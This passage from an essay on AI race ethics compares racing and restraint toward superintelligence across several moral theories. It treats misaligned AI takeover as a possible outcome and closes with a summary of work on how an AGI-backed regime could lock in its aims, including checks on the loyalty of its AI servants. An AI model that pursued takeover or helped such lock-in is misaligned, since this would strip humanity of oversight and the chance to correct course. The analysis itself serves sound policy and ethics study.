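Bostrom leaves aside who wins, but the same figures can be used to calculate v. If the rival kept the medicine for its own people, a fifth of the world, and everyone else lived out their 40 years, the average would be 312 years. If the preferred side would share the medicine with everyone, the average would be 1,400 years, so v is about 0.22 and racing is clearly better. If the preferred side would also keep the medicine for its own, equally large population, v goes back to 1. Long lives also give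 people alive today a personal stake in lock-in, because someone with 1,400 years left has a strong selfish reason to care whether a tyranny lasts for a century or forever, while someone with 40 years left has little.

If restraint delays AI by even one year, the threshold for racing rises from 0.74 to about 0.85, and a two-year delay raises it to 0.96. Someone who cares only about people now alive therefore has two reasons to race that a total utilitarian can almost ignore.

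Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system directly. He therefore thinks it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. This combines racing with restraint, but it only works if the side that gets there first is far enough ahead to stop. Bostrom likes the idea of a leader using up its lead on a pause, since this needs no global enforcement and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He also says that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months.

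People who give extra weight to the worst-off have more reason to hurry. The old and the sick may not live to see a safer launch, and the poor and miserable have less to lose. An exception is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, which holds that years beyond about seventy add little to a life. It favours longer delays, because a failed launch could deprive the young of the only years that matter much. He rejects it, partly because old age might no longer bring the illness and loneliness that make the view tempting.

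Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he has more reason to hurry than most people under Bostrom's model. When another critic complained that readers would take the paper as support for acceleration, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, though he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

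Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) is more cautious but still finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity to take. It also suggests that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk.

Bostrom notes that the risk in his simplest model can stand for the fraction of people who die as well as for the chance that everyone does. The model therefore implies that a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years would be worthwhile, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56, even though only the survivors would benefit. Many people will find this harder to accept than the 97% figure.

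### When reducing suffering comes first

A negative utilitarian in the *Discussion Thread* debate wrote that reducing suffering is the only thing that matters and that extinction itself is not bad. On this view, no future can be better than an empty one. A painless catastrophe is worth 0, and a victory by either side is worth less than 0 unless it abolishes suffering completely.

The usual threshold then reverses. Racing is better unless the rival's world would contain less than 74% as much suffering as the preferred side's. If both worlds would contain equal suffering, the chooser has no reason to prefer either winner but should still race, because racing makes extinction more likely.

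The answer depends on whether catastrophe would end suffering. A participant in the debate pointed out that even human extinction would leave wild animals behind, and they might go on suffering for millions of years. If the rival's world would contain twice as much suffering as the preferred side's, restraint is better only if a world run by misaligned AI would contain nearly five times as much. If the two sides' worlds would be equally bad, restraint is better if the AI's world would be worse than theirs.

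Most people who worry about suffering also care about happiness. They might expect the preferred side's world to contain 100 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, and the rival's world to contain 100 and 6. If a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness, v is 94/98, or 0.96, and restraint is better. If it counts ten times as much, v is 40/80, or 0.5, and racing is better. Racing becomes the better choice above a weight of about 5.7. Above about 17, the rival's victory is worse than extinction, and above 50, the preferred side's victory is too.

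People can fear a rival's victory without thinking it would bring the worst suffering. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a forum post, describes permanent and total victory for one's ideological enemies as a bad outcome that is easy to imagine but not exactly the worst possible. For someone who mainly fears torture on a vast scale, an AI takeover may be the greater danger.

*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) defines antinatalism as the view that human extinction is better than long survival, even if the additional people would be happy and harm nobody. An antinatalist who expects both winners to create equally large populations has no reason to prefer either, but would favour racing because it is more likely to end in extinction.

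Few people who hold such views want to bring extinction about. When someone in the debate asked a participant who expected a bad future why they would not work to increase extinction risk, the answer was that it would be hard to do without breaking good rules such as not lying and not killing people. Those rules count against racing too, if its only attraction is the extra chance that everyone dies. (Pettigrew reached his similar conclusion by way of risk aversion, and the reply that there are better ways to prevent misery applies here as well.)

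### Whose complaint is strongest?

Contractualists reject adding up harms and benefits across people. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is right if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Emma Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, describes two restrictions on complaints against a principle. People may complain only about what the principle does to them personally, and the chooser must compare their complaints one by one, so a hundred people's headaches never outweigh one person's death.

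In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied contractualism to extinction. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, or traumatize them. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) explains that she and Johann Frick agree with Scanlon that people cannot have an interest in being brought into existence. On that reasoning, nobody could complain if everyone happily stopped having children, but if an AI catastrophe killed eight billion people, each of them would have a very strong complaint.

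Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that future people would have little influence on a contractualist even if their claims were as good as ours. Curran imagines a philanthropist who can either save ten dying patients almost for certain or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster killing all 100 million people in a country. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, but it would improve each person's chance of survival by only one in two million, while each patient would gain a whole life. So the patients' claims are stronger.

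Curran argues that the philanthropist can't appeal to the 50 people the research can be expected to save, whoever they turn out to be, because there are no such people. Either the disaster happens and everyone dies, or it doesn't and nobody does. That leaves 100 million complaints about death, each of which counts for very little because the research changes the probability of disaster so slightly.

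Her argument does not rule out the complaint against racing, because a risk of 5 percentage points is 100,000 times as large as a risk of one in two million. But citizens of the preferred side may also have a complaint against restraint. At v = 0.5, restraint lowers expected value for each of them by 0.0475. If the rival's citizens have the opposite preferences, racing lowers expected value for each of them by 0.1225. Their complaint is then stronger, so racing is wrong even if the preferred side has far more citizens.

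However, one person can also reverse the verdict. If the rival would persecute someone so cruelly that v is −1 for them, that person loses 0.34 from restraint, more than anybody else in the example loses from racing. A contractualist would then have to race for the sake of a small minority, or even a single dissident.

A dying patient might have an even stronger complaint against restraint. If racing would produce a cure just in time and restraint would delay it by a year, the patient has an 85% chance of survival with racing and none with restraint. Everyone else can complain only that racing exposes them to an extra 5% risk of death. A contractualist who trusted that forecast would have to favor racing, regardless of who was likely to win.

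That conclusion is hard to believe, and Curran discusses a similar case. A government can protect a city of ten million people from a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of killing them all, or it can save one man, Donald, from a fatal illness. Contractualism seems to require saving Donald, which Curran concedes is hard to accept. One of her defences is that a large enough programme of disaster protection will almost certainly save somebody eventually, which can justify the programme as a whole. But that defence depends on there being many separate disasters, and there may be only one race to superintelligence.

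### May anyone impose the risk?

The comparison with the dying patient leaves out who causes the deaths. The patient would die of an illness, but if haste in the race caused a catastrophe, the people who chose to race would be responsible for it. Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, and that it is wrong to expose others to serious danger without their consent.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explained the hikers' case by a duty to avoid significant risks of harming people without their consent, though they do not insist that this duty exists. The duty would also explain why you may, without asking, give a friend a raffle ticket instead of cash of the same value, since losing the raffle does the friend no harm. Racing is like the raffle in that it offers a chance of a better world, but it also adds a chance of death.

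The word "significant" is needed because a ban on every risk of death would forbid driving. On Bostrom's figures, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a year. The 5 percentage points that racing adds equal about 70 years of that risk, imposed on everyone at once. A threshold high enough to permit this would probably protect people from very little.

One way to express the constraint is to count a harm that the chooser imposes k times as heavily as an equal harm that the chooser fails to prevent. When v is positive, racing is better only if

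0.145·(1 − v) > k · 0.05·v

When k is 1, v has to be below the familiar 0.74. The limit falls to 0.49 when k is 3 and to 0.22 when k is 10. The calculation is the same as for a president who dreads making things worse. That president's caution depended on treating restraint as the default, and here there is a reason to do so, because racing creates the extra danger.

A negative v doesn't remove the objection either. In the expected value calculation, a death that spares someone from the rival's rule then counts as a benefit to that person. A believer in rights can answer that nobody may make that choice for another person, since some people would rather live under a terrible regime than die.

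But restraint may fail the test too. In the running example it still carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and part of that presumably comes from the preferred side's own systems. A strict constraint would forbid that side to build dangerous AI at all, even if the rival then built it less carefully and the total risk rose from 10% to 12%. This is because a right not to be endangered limits what each actor may do but doesn't require anyone to minimize the total danger. Anyone who finds the extra 2 percentage points unacceptable has abandoned the strict constraint and is weighing consequences again.

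Consent could in principle permit either option. A government might claim to consent on behalf of its own citizens, but it can hardly do so for people in other countries. It might instead appeal to self-defence, since people may normally endanger an aggressor to protect themselves. That argument is weak for racing, because racing endangers bystanders everywhere and might be unnecessary if a safer measure would stop the rival.

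### Freedom, country and civilization

Many supporters of racing would say that the rival's rule is bad even if its subjects are happy. Republican political philosophers, such as Philip Pettit, offer a reason. They hold that a person is unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that power is never used against them.

A moral theory might assign half the value of a future to well-being and half to freedom of this sort. If the rival would provide 90% as much well-being as the preferred side but no freedom, and the preferred side would make everyone free, v is 0.45 and racing is better.

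But the preferred side would also hold overwhelming power. If it answered only to its own voters and allies, who make up a tenth of the world's people, everyone else would still be dominated. Its victory would then be worth 0.55 and the rival's 0.45, so v would be about 0.82 and restraint would be better. In this example, racing is worthwhile only if the preferred side extends real freedom to at least 21% of humanity. If anyone survived a loss of control to an AI, they would be dominated more completely than under either side.

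Loyalty to one's own country supports racing only under certain conditions. Suppose a country has 4% of the world's people, its citizens put v at 0.3, and everyone else is indifferent between the two winners. Racing then benefits each citizen by 0.0865 and harms each foreigner by 0.05. A leader who values everyone equally should hold back, and would have to count each citizen about 14 times as much as a foreigner to justify racing. If the citizens instead put v at 0.8, racing would be bad even for them, so no amount of loyalty would justify it.

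Someone might also value the survival of rational life and civilization for its own sake, the second of the four reasons Finneron-Burns considers. Civilization survives whichever side wins, so v is close to 1 and restraint is better. But this view, like the rule of preserving human-originating civilization, gives little reason to fear an AI takeover unless only *human* civilization matters.

### The verdicts side by side

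The table uses the running example's probabilities.

| View | Preferred side's victory | Rival's victory | Catastrophe | v | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | All the well-being it creates | The same measure | 0, if AI creates no well-being | The ratio of the two | Racing if the rival creates less than 74% as much |
| Average utilitarian | How good future lives are | The same measure | The average stays where it is | Negative if lives fall below the past average | Racing if v is below 0.74 |
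| Person-affecting | Up to 1,400 more years each | The same, if the rival shares | Death of everyone now alive | 1 if shared and equally good, 0.22 if hoarded | Racing if hoarded or if restraint takes over 2.4 years |
| Negative utilitarian | Below 0 | Below 0 | 0 if it ends suffering | Usual threshold reversed | Usually racing |
| Contractualist | Differs from person to person | Differs from person to person | Death of everyone now alive | No single figure | Depends on the strongest complaint |
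| Rights against imposed risk | Cannot justify large unconsented risks | The same | A grave wrong by whoever caused it | Matters only if the right can give way | Against racing, and perhaps against restraint |
| Freedom from domination | Good if power is accountable | Bad even if people are happy | Death or total domination | 0.45 or 0.82 in the examples | Depends on how many people the preferred side frees |
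| Loyalty to country | Good for compatriots | Bad for compatriots | Kills compatriots too | Low for compatriots | Racing if loyalty is strong and v is low |
| Survival of civilization | Civilization continues | Civilization continues | The worst outcome, if nothing replaces us | Close to 1 | Restraint |

### Do most theories put survival first?

One participant in the *Discussion Thread* debate argued that most moral frameworks, though not all, recommend reducing extinction risk, and said they had seen no other idea for shaping the future with such wide support. This is plausible as a claim about what people can agree on, since even rival powers want to avoid extinction.

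The verdicts in the table don't support the much stronger claim that most theories rank avoiding extinction *above* improving who controls the future. Only two of the views oppose racing regardless of how bad the rival is. One is a strict right against imposed risk, which forbids endangering people but doesn't require anyone to save humanity. The other is a concern for human civilization as such, if it gives little weight to how people live.

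Most of the other theories put survival first only under certain conditions. Total and average utilitarians do so if the rival would create a future nearly as good as the preferred side's. For people who count only those now alive, the rival must also share its medicine, and restraint must not take too long. Contractualists need to be confident that the rival would not persecute anyone horribly, and that no dying patient is waiting for a cure that only speed would bring. For those who value freedom, the ranking depends on whether the preferred side would share power. A patriot has to think either that defeat would be tolerable or that foreigners count for nearly as much as compatriots.

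Negative utilitarians and antinatalists reject the claim because they do not consider extinction a loss in itself. They may still oppose racing because extinction would involve killing people or because a misaligned AI might create even more suffering.

The debate's organizers defined extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, which an AI takeover might not cause. So a total utilitarian who firmly supports preventing extinction in that sense may still think that most of the danger from AI concerns who controls the future. On a person-affecting view, however, an AI that killed everyone now alive would be just as bad whether or not it went on to settle the galaxy.

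## What if one is unsure which moral theory is right?

A president who has considered all these theories may still not know which one to believe. This is *moral uncertainty*, as opposed to uncertainty about facts.

Suppose a chooser takes three views seriously. On the mild view, only well-being matters, and the rival would provide almost as much of it as the preferred side. On the middling view, freedom matters about as much as well-being, so the rival's world would be worth half as much as the preferred side's. On the grim view, life under unchecked power is so bad that the rival's victory would be worse than extinction. The chooser's *credence* in a view is how confident they are that it is right.

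| View | Credence | v | What racing adds to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 65% | 0.95 | −0.040 |
| Middling | 30% | 0.5 | +0.0475 |
| Grim | 5% | −1 | +0.34 |

Restraint is better on the mild view, and racing is better on the other two.

### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest rule is to act on whichever theory one finds most likely. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this My Favourite Theory. It favours restraint here, because the mild view has the most credence.

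However, the rule's advice depends on how finely one divides theories. Suppose the chooser notices that the mild view comes in three versions, with v at 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97, and finds them equally likely. Each version now has a credence of about 22%, so the middling view becomes the favourite at 30% and the rule recommends racing, even though the chooser is still 65% confident that restraint is better.

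Choosing the option that is most likely to be right avoids this problem, because restraint has a 65% chance of being right however many versions of the mild view there are. But this second rule, like the first, ignores how much is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe someone who is 60% confident that eating meat is fine and 40% confident that it is as bad as cannibalism, and who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. Ordering the vegetables seems sensible for this person, but both rules favour the meat.

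In an example from Newberry and Ord, a diner called Kira gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, and divides the rest among three views that object to pork, one of which also objects to clams. If she follows the view she finds most likely, she should order the pork pie. If she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she should order the linguine with clams. If she also weighs how much is at stake on each view, she should probably order the lentil curry.

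### Averaging across theories

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend choosing the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*, a rule that takes account of stakes. An option's *choiceworthiness* on a theory is how strong the theory's reasons for choosing it are. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average of its choiceworthiness across theories, weighted by one's credence in each. They treat this rule as the default, and look for other rules where theories don't provide enough information to calculate an average. For example, a strict right against imposed risk may forbid racing without implying any number for how wrong it is.

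The rule applies the standard treatment of factual uncertainty to moral uncertainty. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, point out that people lock their bicycles even if the chance of theft on any given day is below 5%, because losing a bicycle is much worse than turning a key.

If the preferred side's victory is worth 1 and extinction 0 on all three views, the average effect of racing is

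0.65 × (−0.040) + 0.30 × 0.0475 + 0.05 × 0.34 ≈ +0.005

so racing is narrowly better. Another way to see this is that v averages about 0.72, just below the 0.74 threshold. If the chooser dropped the grim view and shared its 5% between the other two in proportion, racing would be worse by about 0.013. A view that the chooser is 95% sure is false has therefore decided the matter.

It could do so only because 1 and 0 meant the same thing on every view. Those numbers only set the scale within a single theory, but using them across theories assumes that the gap between extinction and the best outcome matters equally on all three, and the chooser needs some reason to believe that.

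### What could put theories on one scale?

Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with two populations. One has 4 people with a well-being of 50 each, and the other has 16 people with 25 each. A theory that values total well-being scores them 200 and 400, while one that values average well-being scores them 50 and 25. With equal credence in the two theories, the larger population's expected score is higher by 87.5. But one could just as well multiply the average theory's scores by a million, since this preserves its ranking and all its ratios. The smaller population would then have a far higher expected score.

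Some philosophers conclude that comparisons across theories are meaningless, in which case one can't calculate expected choiceworthiness. Others look for something the theories have in common. The three views about the race may disagree only about how good the rival's victory would be, in which case it is natural to give the preferred side's victory the same value on each. But someone who holds the grim view because they think freedom is enormously valuable should also think that a free world is better than the other views imply. If the preferred side's victory were therefore worth twice as much on the grim view, with v still at −1, racing would be ahead by 0.022 instead of 0.005.

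When theories have too little in common, another approach is to give them equal influence by scaling them so that some measure of their spread is the same. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several versions. One equalizes the gap between the best outcome and an outcome with no value, as the calculation above did. Another equalizes the range from the best outcome to the worst. On the grim view, this range runs from −1 to 1, twice as wide as on the other two, so its figure of 0.34 is halved to 0.17 and restraint comes out ahead by about 0.003.

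Another method equalizes the variance, which measures how far an outcome's value tends to be from the average. Calculating it requires deciding how much weight to give each outcome.

| What the three views have in common | Racing minus restraint | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best outcome and extinction | +0.005 | Racing |
| Gap between the best and worst outcomes | −0.003 | Restraint |
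| Variance, with all three outcomes weighted equally | −0.001 | Restraint |
| Variance, with half the weight on catastrophe | +0.005 | Racing |
| Gap between racing and restraint | −0.30 | Restraint |

The units differ from row to row, so only the signs are comparable. In the last row, every view has the same amount at stake in the choice itself, so the result is 35% minus 65%. The rule then always picks the option most likely to be right.

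Equalizing the gap to extinction makes racing better if the chooser's credence in the grim view exceeds about 3.6%. Equalizing the range raises that threshold to about 6.9%. The chooser's credence is 5%, so the two methods disagree about whether to race. It is also doubtful that anyone can tell by reflection whether they are 4% or 7% confident in a moral theory.

The range method also has a problem, because its result depends on what else is on the list of outcomes. Suppose the chooser adds a hell that all three views value at −1, and that neither racing nor restraint could bring about. Every view now has a range of 2, so the grim view no longer loses half its weight compared with the others, and racing wins again. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a similar case, in which a grant-maker is choosing among three serious proposals and a fourth applicant asks for money to inject rats with random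 chemicals. The rat proposal is not a serious contender on either of the grant-maker's theories. But if the range covers every proposal, including it shrinks the differences among the other three to a seventh of their former size on a theory that gives weight to all animals. One repair is to leave out of the range any option that another option beats on some theory and at least matches on all the rest.

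### When an unlikely theory takes over

Philosophers call it *fanaticism* when an improbable theory controls a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman called Heiyau who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. She still devotes nearly all her time, money and energy to helping them, because about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time.

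The race could quite easily turn Heiyau's way. If v were −1,000 on the grim view instead of −1, and the gap between extinction and the best outcome stayed equal across views, a credence of one in 15,000 in the grim view would be enough to make racing better. A view on which an AI takeover was equally terrible would count against racing. But racing changes the chance of a rival victory by much more than the chance of catastrophe, so the chooser would have to find this second view about four times as credible as the first for the two to cancel out. The answer would then depend on the ratio of two tiny credences that no one could justify, and the other 99.9% of the chooser's moral beliefs would hardly matter.

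Greaves and Ord show that something similar happens in population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist. They compare the Total View, which values outcomes as total utilitarians do, with several rivals, including a strict person-affecting view. In their example, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people born each century and each living a hundred years. The present generation can cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being.

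With 10,000 generations in the future, the sacrifice saves a tenth of a generation in expectation on the Total View and loses a thousandth of one. The net benefit is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view. If an existing person's well-being matters equally on both theories, the chooser should make the sacrifice as long as their credence in the Total View is more than about 1% of their credence in the other view. In a second example, about settling 100,000 planets, the ratio is a hundred million to one. As the possible population grows, any nonzero credence in the Total View eventually outweighs the rival theories that Greaves and Ord analyse, apart from some close relatives of the Total View.

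Like Bostrom's argument about delay, their extinction example does not consider who wins. Applied to the race, the example shows which theory to consult but not what to do. Suppose v is 0.9 on the Total View, but 0.22 for people now alive because the rival would hoard its medicine. If the future could hold 10,000 times as much well-being as the present generation, a credence in the Total View above about one in 3,000 favours restraint. If v were 0.6 on the Total View, both theories would favour racing.

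Critical-level views, which are among those close relatives, can reverse the verdict. On these views, adding a person improves the world only if their life is better than some fixed standard. Greaves and Ord show that credence in several such views works like credence in a single view with an averaged standard. Suppose future lives would average 8 under the preferred side and 6.5 under the rival, with equally large populations. On the Total View, v is 6.5/8, or about 0.81, and restraint is better. But if the chooser splits their credence equally between the Total View, whose standard is 0, and a critical-level view with a standard of 5, the averaged standard is 2.5. Then v falls to 4/5.5, or about 0.73, and racing is better. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, adds that asymmetric views, which treat good and bad lives differently, also have stakes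 that grow without limit.

Each way of restraining fanatical theories has a drawback. If the range is equalized, the grim view needs at least 6% credence to make racing better, however low its v, but the result again depends on the list of outcomes. A chooser could also give very little credence to theories with extravagant stakes. Greaves and Ord recommend this for a "hysterical" theory that is identical to an ordinary one except that everything matters a million times more. Such low credence is harder to justify for a theory like the Total View, which has serious arguments behind it.

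The last possibility is to accept fanaticism. Newberry and Ord cite a result that Beckstead proved for uncertainty about facts. Any way of handling uncertainty must do at least one of three unattractive things: sometimes let tiny probabilities of enormous gains dominate, sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain because of an arbitrarily small loss of probability, or rank options in a circle.

### Does moral uncertainty weaken Dichotomy?

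Maxipok works best if Dichotomy is true, that is, if nearly all futures are close to worthless or close to the best. The case for maxipok is weaker for someone who only thinks Dichotomy is quite likely. Suppose the rival's world is as good as the preferred one if Dichotomy is true and half as good if it is false. Suppose also that the gap in value between extinction and the best outcome is the same in both cases. Restraint then has the higher expected choiceworthiness only if the chooser is at least 49% confident in Dichotomy.

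That figure would fall if the best futures were far better on the theories that support Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi check whether a low ceiling on value has this effect. If theories agree on the range of value, or on the gap between the best outcome and zero, the best outcome is equally good with or without the ceiling. If they instead agree on the variance, or on the badness of a standard small harm such as a stubbed toe, the best outcome is worse with the ceiling, at least if badness has no similar limit. None of these ways of comparing theories gives extra weight to theories with a ceiling.

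In the earlier example of a ceiling, the preferred side would create a total well-being of 4 and the rival 2. With the ceiling, v was 0.83, which favours restraint, and without it v was 0.5, which favours racing. If both theories are scaled to give the preferred world the same value, restraint is better only if the chooser is more than 73% confident in the ceiling. If they are instead scaled to give the first small unit of well-being the same value, the preferred world is worth 4 without the ceiling and 0.8 with it, and the required confidence rises to 93%. Someone who is cautious because they think value has a limit should therefore be less cautious if they are unsure whether it does.

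MacAskill and Assadi also consider an argument from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If good societies do not converge on the best future, perhaps there is no moral truth to discover, and then perhaps little is at stake. They reply that realism does not guarantee convergence, since their immortal dictator might ignore the moral truth. The possibility that a rival's world never improves should therefore not be discounted.

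### Letting the theories bargain

Newberry and Ord propose treating theories more like political parties than bets. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the chooser's credence, here 65 for the mild view, 30 for the middling view and 5 for the grim view. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and suggest compromises before they vote. Bostrom (2009) had described the idea earlier, as a metaphor he did not think was "literally and exactly correct".

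An ordinary majority vote would let the 65 mild delegates ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord therefore stipulate that the delegates believe a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. This gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. The chooser then skips the lottery and takes the option with the most votes, though real politicians would soon notice this deception.

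If racing and restraint are the only options, restraint wins by 65 votes to 35. But suppose restraint can come with a power-sharing treaty that guarantees the loser territory and a say in joint decisions. The preferred side would have to share too, so its victory would be worth 0.97 on every view. The treaty would raise v to 0.96 on the mild view, 0.6 on the middling view and −0.25 on the grim view.

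| View | Restraint | Racing | 35% chance of racing, otherwise restraint | Restraint with treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.878 | 0.837 | 0.863 | 0.869 |
| Middling | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.692 | 0.707 |
| Grim | 0 | 0.34 | 0.119 | 0.324 |

The treaty is not the best option on any view, but it is better than the lottery on all three, so every delegate has a reason to vote for it. It also has the highest expected choiceworthiness, whether the views are scaled to agree on the gap to extinction or on the range. A good third option can therefore settle a choice that depended heavily on the scale when there were only two options.

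The treaty is worth signing only if the rival is likely to keep it. Assuming the preferred side would honour the treaty and the rival's victory would be as bad as before if the rival broke it, the treaty has the highest expected choiceworthiness if the chance of the rival keeping it is above about 56% when the views agree on the gap to extinction, or 53% when they agree on the range. Supporters of racing could reasonably doubt that a regime with superintelligence would honour a promise nobody could enforce.

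Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the idea of a bargain precise with a formula that economists use for negotiations between people. For each theory, take how much better an option is than what would happen if the talks failed, and raise that gain to the power of one's credence in the theory. Then choose the option for which the product of these numbers is largest:

(gain on theory 1)^(credence in theory 1) × (gain on theory 2)^(credence in theory 2) × …

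This needs no common scale between the theories, because doubling the units of one theory multiplies the product by the same factor for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged.

It is hard to decide what would happen if the talks failed, because theories do not really negotiate. If failure means getting the worst option on each view, the formula selects the treaty. If it means racing, because the companies are already competing, the treaty is worse than racing on the middling view, so the outcome is racing. If it means restraint, the treaty is worse than restraint on the mild view, so the outcome is restraint. The choice of fallback therefore affects the result as much as the choice of scale affected expected choiceworthiness.

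Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise two further problems. If the only options are racing and restraint, and failure to reach a bargain is treated as the worst option on each view, the formula recommends a lottery with a 35% chance of racing. People torn between two charities often want to split their money, but few would be just as happy to toss a coin and give it all to one. A government that decided by lottery whether to join the AI race would look absurd.

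The other problem with bargaining is that its answer depends on which decisions one considers together. Delegates who discuss only the race have nothing to trade. If they also discuss security against theft, the grim delegates can give up racing in return for strong protection of the preferred side's models, which might do almost as much as racing to keep the rival from winning. Considering every decision at once would avoid arbitrary divisions, but is impossible in practice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

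*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explores a variant in which each theory's representative receives a share of the chooser's resources in proportion to the chooser's credence in that theory. This suits dividing a budget better than deciding whether to race, though a government could still spend 5% of its AI budget on what matters most under the grim view.

### Should moral uncertainty affect what we do at all?

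Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, deny that people should hedge between moral theories. On this objection, moral error differs from factual error. Someone who takes an umbrella on a day that turns out dry has made no mistake, because they could not have known it would stay dry. But if racing is wrong, it is wrong whatever the president's credences, and having been 35% confident that it was right is no defence. Harman argues that moral ignorance does not generally excuse wrongdoing. Weatherson suspects that people who hedge care more about being in the right than about those their actions affect.

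Greaves and Ord call this approach "singularly unhelpful" to people who are unsure, since they cannot follow the advice to act on the true theory without knowing which it is. The usual reply is that "should" has two senses. What the president should do can mean either what is actually right or what makes sense given what the president has reason to believe.

MacAskill and colleagues support the second sense with a case in which every theory a person takes seriously permits one option and forbids another. Choosing the forbidden option seems a failure of conscience, even if it happens to be right on a theory the person has never considered. Suppose a president is sure that v is either 0.8 or 0.95. Restraint has the higher expected value either way. If v was really 0.3, racing would have been the better choice, but a president who raced would deserve no credit for it.

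This reply shows that credences matter when all of one's theories agree, but not that averaging is the right response when they conflict. Averaging seems wrong in some conflicts. Suppose a president has 5% credence in a theory on which foreigners' lives count for nothing, and that the president's theories agree about the value of compatriots' lives. Averaging would discount every foreign death in a catastrophe by 5%, and it is hard to see why a president's doubts about whether foreigners matter should make them count for less.

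## Does keeping options open favour avoiding catastrophe?

Someone who can't work out which moral theory is right might leave the question to future people who will know more. That requires those people to exist, which looks like a reason to put survival first.

*Option value* is the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. Bostrom appealed to it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, arguing that because we may be badly confused about what is valuable, we should protect and improve humanity's ability to recognize value and steer towards it. In *The Precipice*, Ord developed the idea by proposing that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to decide what to do with the future, a stage he calls the Long Reflection.

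Under this argument, someone with no idea whether the future will be good can still follow maxipok. Suppose they think a civilization spread across the stars is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, because they don't know how to weigh its happiness against its suffering. If humanity would spread regardless, the future is worth 0 on average, and preventing extinction gains nothing. But if later generations find out which value is right and choose not to spread in the bad case, the future is worth either 1 or 0, which averages 0.5, so preventing extinction is worthwhile.

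Bostrom asked for more than survival, though. People who live under a regime that never lets them learn or change course have also lost their options. Keeping options open therefore puts survival ahead of stopping the rival only if the rival's rule would be easier to reverse than extinction.

### How likely does reform have to be?

Suppose v is 0.5, but the rival's world has a chance r of later becoming as good as the preferred one. The rival's world is then worth 0.5 + 0.5r, and restraint is better if this exceeds 0.74, which happens when r is above about 49%. The required chance falls to about 15% if v is 0.7 and rises to 87% if v is −1.

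On Bostrom's scale of billions of years, it hardly matters how long the reform takes.

A world that can improve can also get worse. A comment on the EA Forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* calls this "option disvalue". If the rival's world also has a 10% chance of falling to −1, the required chance of reform rises from 49% to about 79%.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill questions whether extinction really has an r of zero. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. Even if none did, he gives aliens around a 50% chance of settling our part of the universe. If these successors did as well as we would, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than people assume. In the running example, a catastrophe would then be worth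 about 0.56 at v = 0.5, and reform would need a 78% chance for restraint to be better.

That discount applies better to a plague than to an AI takeover, since the AI would survive and might not leave room for anyone else. The value of the future would then depend on whether the AI ever developed good goals.

### Could a regime backed by AI last forever?

The chance of reform can't be higher than the chance that the regime remains open to change. So at v = 0.5, option value isn't enough to justify restraint for anyone who thinks the rival's rule has more than about a 51% chance of being permanent.

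Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays relied on lock-in, which he listed among their weakest points. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said it rested partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later co-wrote a much fuller case, *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023).

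They argue that a regime with artificial general intelligence could solve three problems that have ended past regimes. The first is preserving its aims. Writing records only a little of what its writers thought, whereas an AI could store a whole mind, or a detailed understanding of the founders' wishes, and apply it to new cases. Backups would protect the data from accidents. If hardware faults are independent, each extra copy of a calculation makes errors much rarer, so the hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

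The second problem is keeping the regime's servants loyal. An AI has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its values. To check for this, the regime could reload an earlier version, or brief several copies differently and let them argue. If these checks failed, it could ban the kinds of philosophy that lead to doubt, or stop technological progress altogether.

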